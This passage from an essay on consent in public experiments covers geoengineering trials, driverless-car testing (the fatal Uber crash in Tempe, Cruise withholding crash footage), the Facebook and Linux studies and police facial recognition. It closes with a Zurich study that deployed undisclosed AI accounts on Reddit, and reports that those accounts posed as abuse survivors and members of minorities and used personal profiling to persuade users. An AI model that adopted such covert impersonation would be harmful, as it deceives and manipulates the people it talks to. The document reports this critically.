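The committee planned a "listening-based" consultation in Sweden and expected the flight to be delayed until 2022. Louise Bedsworth, who had chaired the committee, acknowledged in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the consultation never took place. The team stopped work in 2023. Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Frank Keutsch, the principal investigator, gave up the experiment in March 2024. He said it was time to pursue other avenues of research.

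In its final report, the committee recommended five reviews for future projects, covering engineering safety, finances, law, scientific merit and engagement with society. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* lists the committee's advice on engagement, which included starting as early as possible, involving social scientists, not assuming what worries a community, and having a plan for responding. The committee could not start early itself, because Harvard created it several years into the project. Bedsworth wrote that outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, at worst, as a way to justify the experiment. Harvard had also designed it for the wrong country; when the committee disbanded, Talati recalled that it was intended for an experiment in the United States.

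### Salt spray in Alameda

The researchers behind the next experiment, by contrast, said as little as possible. In April 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They wanted to see how well their sprayer worked and how the particles spread over water, as a step towards brightening clouds. They planned to use less than 100 tons of salt a year, or at most about a quarter of a ton a day. This was far more than SPICE or SCoPEx would have released, although sea air already contains salt.

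The organisers had permission from city staff and had checked that they were complying with the law, but they set up no advisory committee and consulted no residents beforehand. Jinnah and Dove quote a New York Times report that the organisers kept the details "tightly held" because they feared that critics would try to stop them. A day after that report, SilverLining, a non-profit that helped fund the work, announced that the ship would also serve as a place for public engagement.

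Local officials and residents learned the full extent of the experiment only after it had begun. The city paused the spraying, and residents and national environmental groups objected. Talati reports that independent studies found no harm to public health or the environment. The city council still voted unanimously to end the experiment. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes residents' worries about health and transparency. It quotes a speaker at the council meeting who said that the organisers "went to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny", a complaint that findings about the salt's safety could not have answered.

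### Objecting to the programme

SPICE's own members withdrew their test, a host refused to launch the Harvard balloon, and an elected council closed the Alameda site after studies had found no harm. No regulator stopped any of these tests on safety grounds.

The two sides in the SCoPEx dispute mostly agreed about the physical risk. Larsson-Blind accepted that the equipment flight had limited risks, but objected to it because it was "a piece of the puzzle". A letter from environmental groups to the Swedish government, published by Geoengineering Monitor, likewise argued that the purpose of the flight was to prepare for releasing particles later, which was correct and which the Harvard team had also said. Target Malaria similarly asked villagers in Burkina Faso to accept sterile mosquitoes as a step towards a gene drive.

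The objection is stronger for tests that do more to bring the programme closer. SPICE would have tested a way of delivering particles, and Watson himself felt that demonstrating the technology was somewhat premature. Some of his colleagues answered that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, so the hose would not make anything new possible. SCoPEx would mainly have measured how particles behave and how they affect the chemistry of the air. Evidence that they damage the ozone layer would have been an argument against using them.

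It seems odd, then, that SCoPEx drew the broader opposition. More than 30 Indigenous organisations around the world later signed a letter asking Harvard to abandon it. The team's openness about its purpose may have been part of the reason. The project's draft plan for public engagement also hurt it. According to the Saami Council's letter, the plan held that no research project should have to answer questions about moral hazard or about who would decide on deployment. A chemist might understandably want that rule, since an experiment on particles cannot settle the politics of climate change. But the objectors most wanted to ask those questions, and no other body was responsible for answering them, so they took their objections to the people who could stop the flight.

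### Does a harmless test need permission?

The researchers argue that people consent to being exposed to something, so if a test exposes nobody, there is nothing to consent to. Scientists already run larger outdoor experiments without this kind of trouble. Talati mentions researchers who poured thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into a Florida estuary to study a way of removing carbon dioxide. If a test's purpose can make it unacceptable, the same flight may be fine one year and forbidden the next. Something like this happened with the SCoPEx gondola. When the project ended, Harvard expected to reuse the gondola for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering, which would pose the same risk to anyone underneath.

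Purpose does matter in ordinary life, however. A homeowner who doesn't mind a surveyor crossing her lawn may still object if the survey is for a road through her house. She also has good reason to object before anyone has spent money on the road. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes how Indigenous peoples have learned that "consultation" often means hearing what others have already decided, and that their only chance to stop a project is often at the start. Collingridge's control dilemma is another reason to object early.

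When an experiment's physical risk is negligible, the people nearby do not need to consent individually. In Norfolk, where the test involved two baths of water, a routine safety check would have been enough to protect them. But a safety check does not authorise a research programme to develop something that could alter the weather in every country. That permission has to come from a public body that is free to discuss the programme's goal and can refuse to pay for the next step. The SPICE stage gate was an early attempt at this, though it belonged to a funder and covered a single project.

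Some objectors would not accept even that. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* (2021) argues that so many people, including future generations, would feel the effects that no consultation could produce legitimate consent. Jim Thomas of ETC Group, another opponent of geoengineering, complained that researchers respond to a refusal by promising to consult better. His remarks appear in a statement posted by Wakeford (2020), which the group misdated by a year.

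Thomas is right that consultation is not consent. But if no process could ever lead to consent, the complaint that Harvard failed to consult anyone is much weaker. The Saami Council faced this problem because it criticised the lack of dialogue but also declined to talk. It can fairly reply that the invitation came only after it had objected, when Harvard already had an agreement to fly. The underlying requirement of free, prior and informed consent is itself ambiguous. The legal scholar Aaron Cooper writes in *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* that it can mean a right to hear and be heard, or an actual transfer of some power to decide.

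Consent to such research is possible. Australian researchers asked the Manduburra, the traditional owners of land and water near the Great Barrier Reef, before testing cloud brightening there. The Manduburra agreed, and an observer from the group took part. Local people presumably had a strong interest in the reef. Consent was less clear for an earlier experiment off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, which fertilised the ocean with iron. One of the islands' two Haida band councils approved it, but many Haida said the council had not expressed the majority's view.

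### Can a few people block knowledge for everyone?

Supporters of research have a more serious complaint, that a small group can deny everyone else information they may badly need. If warming becomes unmanageable, governments may turn to solar geoengineering even if no one has studied it, and ignorance would then be dangerous. The Saami might also suffer from that ignorance, since midwinter thaws already coat their pastures in ice and keep reindeer from reaching food. MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) adds that burdensome rules discourage responsible researchers, while irresponsible ones continue out of sight.

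But the Saami Council did not have that much power. It helped close one launch site, and Keith immediately said that the test could move to the United States. The team had nearly three years to arrange the move but never flew. Jinnah and Dove attribute the project's end to technical problems as well as difficulties with public engagement. Losing one site need not have ended the research, as was also true when Key Haven refused engineered mosquitoes.

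The knowledge at stake was also modest. The equipment flight would have shown how well a gondola steered. Even the later particle releases might have taught less than their supporters hoped, because scientists do not yet know how small an outdoor experiment can be and still reduce the main uncertainties. e-mc2.gr's *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here’s how*, an article by two supporters of research, reports that one British-funded project is trying to find out. If a few kilograms of particles are enough, the case for small tests becomes much stronger, but if many tons are needed, researchers can no longer argue that the risk is negligible.

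The Council's demand for full global consensus is harder to defend than its refusal to accept the flight over Saami land. A people can reasonably decide what happens in its homeland. But requiring everyone to agree before research can happen anywhere would give every government a veto, including any that found the research inconvenient. The all-affected principle supports giving everyone a say in solar geoengineering, but not a veto.

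The people who wanted the test were also few. A university laboratory designed it, private donors including Bill Gates supported it, and a committee made up almost entirely of Americans reviewed it. An objection to a small council stopping research that might help everyone would also apply to such a small group starting a programme that might affect everyone.

### Outdoor tests after the cancellations

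One of SCoPEx's leaders concluded from Sweden that "we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth quotes the remark with alarm, but it has some logic, since the Harvard team published its plans and never flew, while secrecy let the Alameda team run its sprayer briefly. That secrecy then became one of the main reasons for stopping the Alameda experiment.

*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), written by the committee's members, recommends shared rules, set in advance, so that each project does not have to invent its own. Britain has come closest to this so far. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative science, announced support for 22 solar geoengineering projects, five of which include small, controlled outdoor experiments. An independent committee oversees the programme,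 paying particular attention to the outdoor work. Talati, a member of the independent committee, points out that ARIA answers to elected officials and must handle public requests for information.

This is an improvement on SCoPEx, because the oversight covers a whole programme and the money is public. Prominent scientists have still criticised ARIA for supporting the experiments at all. Geoengineering Monitor goes too far in calling them a direct breach of international moratoria. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the most often cited decision in 2010. It is not binding, and Jinnah and Dove note that it does not cover small experiments with no effect on biodiversity.

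Private companies have faced much less scrutiny. In 2022 an American startup called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in the Mexican state of Baja California. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit large-scale solar geoengineering, citing the lack of consultation among its reasons, and the company stopped its work there. The restrictions that various governments have adopted or proposed differ a good deal in what they would stop:

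| Year | Who acted | What they did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | Invited governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until proper controls exist | Small tests with no such effect; the United States is not a party |
| 2023 | Mexico | Announced a ban on large-scale solar geoengineering | Perhaps small tests with consent, since Mexico later condemned experiments that lacked it |
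| 2023 | African environment ministers | Called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering | Everything, until governments conclude such an agreement |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Banned releases meant to affect temperature, weather or sunlight | Possibly tests meant only to measure |
| 2025 | Legislators in 19 US states | Introduced similar bills by April | The effect on research, which is unclear |

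The American bills draw heavily on the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. Their sponsors are trying to stop spraying that is not happening, but the laws could still restrict real researchers. A statewide ban would also overrule a town willing to host a test, leaving its residents with no more say than a secret experiment would.

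No international body has begun to govern this research. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, governments could not agree even to request a report on setting up a public collection of information about solar geoengineering. Talati wrote in December 2025 that no existing institution was able or willing to govern the research.

By then another startup, Stardust Solutions, had raised $60 million to develop a reflective particle that it planned to patent and sell to governments. SPICE had cancelled a test that would have used two baths of water, partly because of a patent application that the applicants said was not for profit. Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research and no information about its outdoor work, though it promised papers for early 2026. ARIA's oversight committee supervises only research that ARIA funds, so it has no authority over Stardust.

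## Driverless cars tested on public roads, 2015 to 2026

Driverless cars were the first AI agents to be field-tested among large numbers of bystanders, including pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and fire crews stuck behind stalled cars. The cancelled atmospheric experiments would have exposed almost nobody to harm, but driverless cars can kill, and companies have tested them for years among people who never agreed to it.

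Nobody could have collected consent from everyone who shared the road with test cars. On the road in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, about 16,800 vehicles a day used the car's side alone. Permission therefore came from public authorities, and American states gave it on very different terms.

### Arizona's orders and California's permits

Arizona's governor issued an executive order in August 2015 that let companies test without applying for permission. The only condition specific to automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required only companies testing with nobody in the car to send the state a written statement that their vehicles met a few basic requirements, such as being able to stop safely after a failure. The state had no process for checking these statements.

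California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits, each allowing more than the one before. In 2014, it set the rules for testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. It added rules for driverless cars in 2018 and made major revisions in April 2026.

| Permit | Main requirements before 2026 | Main additions for cars in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Earlier testing in controlled conditions; a trained driver who controls or actively monitors the car; crash reports | Reports of system failures and hard braking |
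| Testing without a driver | Earlier testing in conditions like those on the intended roads; constant remote monitoring; a plan for dealing with the police; written notice to local authorities | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver |
| Deployment | The company certifies that the car can obey the rules of the road | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver; a structured case that the car and its operation are safe; crash reports at this stage too |

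The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the state's earlier rules did not require a company to move through the autonomous vehicle permits in order. Local authorities had a right to know where and when driverless tests would happen, but they could not refuse them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a route that the company's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

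The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
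| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected her. Even within the software's limits on braking, the car could have stopped from 45 mph in roughly 140 feet.

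With 1.2 seconds left, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver got no alert during that second. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, leaving any further action to the driver.

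The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and last looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

However, Uber had removed most of the other protections. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. A camera filmed the driver, but the company rarely checked the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, and the testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, so a test that depends on one person's vigilance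 needs other safeguards for when that person's attention lapses.

The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor and noted that methamphetamine may have impaired her judgement. That may explain why she misjudged the car, but a company testing on a city street at night has to expect pedestrians to make such mistakes. Herzberg had no way to know about the weakness with crosswalks, as a recruited participant would have, or even that the approaching car was part of a test.

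Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later. By November 2019 the state had still not changed its rules, so another company could have tested in the same way. The state's permission gave Herzberg very little reason to accept the risk, because no official had examined Uber's precautions on her behalf.

California's rules might not have saved her either. They required a trained driver to actively monitor the road, which Uber's own procedures already required. The NTSB wanted states to require a specific plan for managing inattentive drivers and have experts review it before granting a permit. Pennsylvania came closer to this in guidance influenced by the Tempe crash. Companies testing there above 25 mph needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a single driver. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one.

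### San Francisco asks for smaller steps

By 2023 two companies, Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and Cruise (owned by General Motors), were carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Besides their DMV permits, they needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Both asked the CPUC to let them charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour.

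The city's transport agencies objected. The city had logged almost 600 incidents in a year in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly, drove erratically or otherwise got in the way (San Francisco, 2023). The fire department had filed 55 written reports of cars that blocked fire stations, held up engines or drove into emergency scenes. One Cruise car ran over a hose in use at a fire. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission that a fire can double in size in one minute. Cruise counted 177 times it had to retrieve a car, which took 14 minutes on average. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later weighed "a 15-minute traffic delay" against what he called a massive public benefit.

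The city asked for a staged release rather than a ban. It wanted the commission to keep the new service out of downtown and rush hour, let the fleets grow only in set increments, and give the public 30 days to review performance data before each expansion. This approach is much like the phases proposed for gene drives.

Commission staff ruled that these were policy objections, which the rules did not allow as grounds for a protest, and treated them as comments. The commission also rejected the city's analysis suggesting that Cruise's cars had far more injury crashes per mile than human drivers. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) objected that the analysis covered only six months and about 790,000 miles, and that it compared city streets with a national average for all roads. This was fair criticism, but so few miles could not show that the cars were safe either, and the same resolution said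 that Cruise had a good safety record. The commission's rules did not require companies to reach any set level of performance, so the uncertainty counted against the city.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved requests from Waymo and Cruise by 3 votes to 1. The companies could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, so the vote mainly let them charge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds, formerly managing counsel at Cruise, acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist (CPUC, 2023). The city worried more about growth in the number of cars. Waymo was running about 250 and Cruise up to 300, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023), and the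 commission set no limit on either fleet.

Not everyone in San Francisco shared the city agencies' view. Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support, including some from neighbourhood groups, merchants and organisations of blind people, who have more to gain than most from driverless cars.

### The second movement

A week after the vote, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire department vehicle responding to an emergency, and the two collided. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not impose anything milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

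On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph.

The next day Cruise showed DMV officials a video that ended at the first stop, and did not mention the second movement. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full footage ten days later, according to California DMV (2023). Cruise gave the federal road safety regulator the full video the day after the crash, but left the dragging out of its written report and a later one. Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the omission, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

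On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step. A regulator could not do the same with a gene drive that had already spread. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later ended the taxi service.

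Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million it paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The CPUC imposed $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. The federal regulator imposed $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*, and the criminal case added $500,000.

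Withholding the footage deprived the regulator of information it needed to give permission on behalf of millions of bystanders. Like an individual giving consent, a regulator needs true and complete information, and it gets most of that information from the company it regulates.

### A city without a veto

San Francisco could not stop the cars because California law gives state agencies the power to license them. Los Angeles's transport department asked for cities to have permitting powers, but the California Public Utilities Commission replied that it would not delegate its authority and that cities could still enforce traffic law. San Francisco answered that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against a car with no driver.

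The city used almost every other means available. It collected incident reports from emergency calls and its own staff, asked the commission to suspend the decision and then to rehear it, and went to court. In January 2025 a state appeals court upheld Waymo's permit. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reports that the judges cited evidence of a good safety record and, like the commission, rejected the city's estimate of the crash rate. By then the commission had also allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco, despite protests from local governments in both places (CPUC, 2024).

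Some residents immobilised the cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnets, and one group promised more cones after the August vote (Fortune, 2023). This gave residents a kind of veto, but a limited one, because each cone stopped only one car.

A state senator, Dave Cortese, proposed a law to give cities more control, then shelved it in 2024. The head of the industry's trade association complained in Government Technology that the bill could have forced companies to follow different rules in adjacent cities. That would be a nuisance for a taxi service, and a state agency is better placed than a city council to judge whether software can drive. But local limits are much easier to apply to cars than to mosquitoes, because an operator can close a street to its whole fleet by changing a map. The state could decide whether to allow a trial and let each city decide which streets and hours to permit,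 a split much like the one in the Florida Keys.

Other states divide the power differently. New York State law requires a driver, and in August 2025 New York City gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars with a specialist at the wheel. That year, Boston city councillors considered an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car.

San Francisco's complaints eventually changed California's rules. Legislators passed a law in 2024 in response to the city's public safety officials, and the DMV built it into its 2026 regulations. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can electronically declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*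 (2026). A city can therefore keep driverless cars out of a particular place for as long as an emergency lasts.

The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, location or hours without suspending its permit. San Francisco requested nearly the same limits in 2023, but under these rules the state decides when to impose them. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The notice carries no specified penalty, as the Assembly's paper points out.

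Under the new mileage requirements, a company can move to the next permit after 50,000 miles, about one-sixteenth of the distance the CPUC considered too short to measure Cruise's crash rate. Testing for 50,000 miles can expose major faults, but it is not enough to show that a car is safer than a human driver.

### How safe the cars have been

Much more evidence exists now than in 2023. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly's paper. Since 2021, companies have reported 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths to the federal regulator. These totals are hard to interpret on their own because they combine several companies and don't account for miles driven or fault.

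Waymo's researchers published a better comparison in 2025. In 56.7 million driverless miles across four cities, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. An independent count would be better, but the differences are too large to dismiss just because the company did the counting.

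Deaths are too rare for a confident comparison with human drivers over 61.5 million miles. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.7. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an almost even chance of covering it without a death.

Crash rates also don't show whether many cars can fail at once. This rarely happens with human drivers, who make mistakes mostly independently, but it can happen with cars that run the same software. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A fleet could have an excellent injury record and still block an ambulance during a citywide emergency.

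### Can a good record justify the test afterwards?

The case for moving quickly is that driverless cars could prevent some of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. If they did a tenth of the driving and halved its death rate, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. On these assumptions, each year of delay caused by objections would mean about 2,000 more deaths, mostly of people who had no say in the delay. Defenders of testing can add that people already face risks on the road without individually consenting to them, including the risk from inexperienced 16-year-old drivers.

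This argument is strong against giving every city an unlimited veto, but much weaker against San Francisco's request for slower growth in one city while the companies collected better data. Haste can also cause delay. Uber did not resume testing until nine months after one of its cars killed Herzberg, and Cruise lost its whole service after hiding the dragging from the DMV. Uber would have lost much less time by using a second safety driver, and Cruise by giving an honest account of the crash.

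The comparison with a new driver also slightly supports the critics. A teenager has to pass a state driving test and is personally responsible for what she does on the road, whereas Uber's software in Arizona had passed no such test.

The benefits of safer cars also don't settle who may impose the risks of testing them. Herzberg bore the danger of an early, poorly supervised experiment, while most of the people who gain from safer cars will be others, years later. Waymo's record cannot justify Uber's test in hindsight, because Uber had no such record to offer her. The legitimacy of Waymo's own early tests also depends on what the company and its regulators knew at the time, not on how well its cars later performed.

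However, a good record gives bystanders a reason to accept the next expansion. That reason is stronger if someone independent has checked the figures, if the figures cover blocked fire engines as well as injuries, and if a public body would have acted on bad results. California met the last condition in October 2023, when it took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

So far the record has not persuaded everyone who shares the streets with the cars. The Assembly's paper cites a University of California, Berkeley survey in which 72.5% of riders in San Francisco trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. Riders chose to get in, so they were probably more trusting from the start. In a 2026 poll by a road safety group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements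 would address their concerns.

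## Online communities as unwitting test sites, 2014 to 2026

Unlike pedestrians, who can usually see a driverless car coming, people in an online discussion often cannot tell that software wrote the message they are answering, so they cannot avoid a test or complain while it is running. Volunteers run many of these communities, and no regulator licenses tests there.

### News feeds and flawed patches

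For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users. It left out some positive posts for some users and some negative posts for others, then counted the emotional words they wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand.

When the results appeared in June 2014, many users were furious that nobody had asked their permission. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results. The journal printed an expression of concern but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Each institution could defend its reading of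 the rules, but no one outside Facebook had asked whether the experiment should happen.

The University of Minnesota's ethics board also found no human subjects in a study of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. In August 2020 two of the university's computer scientists used false names to send the project a few patches, most of which hid a new flaw behind a small repair. They wanted to know whether the maintainers, who check every change, would notice. None of the flawed patches was included in the released software.

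In April 2021 more bad patches arrived from the same research group. They came from a different project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then rechecked 435 of its past contributions and found 39 that still needed fixing. The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised, explaining that they had not asked for permission because asking would have put the maintainers on the lookout. The test patches had taken little time to read, and most of the burden came afterwards, when the maintainers no longer trusted anything the university had sent.

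### Cameras in the street

European police forces had meanwhile been testing live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. Like the tests of driverless cars, these trials took place among crowds that nobody could ask individually. The forces differed in whom they looked for and in how easily everyone else could stay away:

| Trial | Whom the cameras looked for | What passers-by could do |
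|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019 | People the police wanted | Nothing at first; later, avoid the cameras |
| South Wales, 2017–2020 | Wanted people and others "where intelligence is required" | Very little; the police relied on their general powers, not on consent |
| Berlin, 2017–2018 | Paid volunteers, 312 in the first phase | Walk through the area with white stickers, not blue ones |
| Nice, 2019 | Volunteers | Stay out of the marked carnival entrance |

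In London, officers stopped people after an alert on 27 occasions and had the right person in ten of them. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old Black schoolboy because of a false match. Some officers also treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, which left the right to opt out worth little. A man who covered his face in Romford was fined for disorderly behaviour.

Testers running a trial like this should be able to answer the question they set out to test, treat the people affected properly, and comply with the law. Consent made accuracy easier to measure, although testers often suggest that it spoils the result. Berlin's volunteers carried transmitters, so the police knew when one of them had passed a camera and could count how often the software missed a face. Police in London and South Wales could not count misses, because they had no way to know how many wanted people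 had walked past unnoticed.

Only a trial with real suspects could show whether the technology helped officers make arrests. But the London trials began without set criteria for success, and the watchlist ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, which made the trials hard to compare. The volunteer trials also had faults. Organisers in Berlin did not tell volunteers about all the data that the transmitters collected, and those in Nice declared success after testing identity checks on eight people.

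In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, misjudged the effect on privacy, and failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. By then it had run 69 trials, including at football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest. When a public authority consents on behalf of a crowd, someone has to set limits beforehand.

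### Bots in a debating forum

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. The forum's rules ban undisclosed use of AI. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view, which makes the forum an obvious place to measure persuasion.

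The researchers described their method in an anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software picked out new posts that could be answered without knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned each one to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply drew only on the post. A personalised reply also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

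For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply, usually after about 15 minutes so that the response did not seem too quick. The researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

| Kind of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
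|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

These differences are big, but they come from fewer than half of the 1,061 posts the bots commented on. The researchers dropped the other 583 because someone had later deleted them. If members who were unmoved or annoyed deleted their posts more often, the AI rates are too high. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the bots' overall success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, which is still twice the human rate.

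The human figure is also easy to beat, because it includes every hasty reply, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. When the researchers made a fairer comparison, with individual members who commented often, the personalised replies outperformed 99% of them. However, a delta shows only that someone found an argument good enough to acknowledge, not that they still believed it a week later. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the study did not control for other bots and trolls, so some of the users it persuaded may have been bots.

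The profiling used to personalise replies was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but personalised replies did no better than generic ones, within the margin of error.

### Invented lives

Sources differ on how many comments the bots posted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783, while the archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532, from 33 accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape. Another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

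In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the archived comments and had people check samples of the labels. They found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a job, a nationality or an experience. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which no language model has, but only 4% claimed formal credentials. An invented experience is harder to challenge than an invented degree, especially on a forum where questioning someone's account of abuse would be cruel.

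They also report that 46% of comments "targeted" an identity, but their examples include passing mentions of teenagers and American tourists, so the share that exploited something personal about the reader must be smaller. They found that the bots disagreed more and cited outside sources more than human members do, but they based that comparison on earlier studies of the forum, not on human replies in the same threads.

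In their review for harm, the researchers let through hundreds of false claims about who was speaking. The median comment was 226 words long and took about a minute to read, so the comments took little of members' time. The harm was that members had discussed rape and racism with someone who did not exist. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.

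### An ethics committee that could only advise

The summary says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university gave a weaker account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, saying that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers told users nothing during the experiment and broke the forum's rules for four months.

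According to the moderators' announcement in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones, without consulting it again. Oxitec also changed its mosquito after the Florida vote, but regulators examined the new strain.

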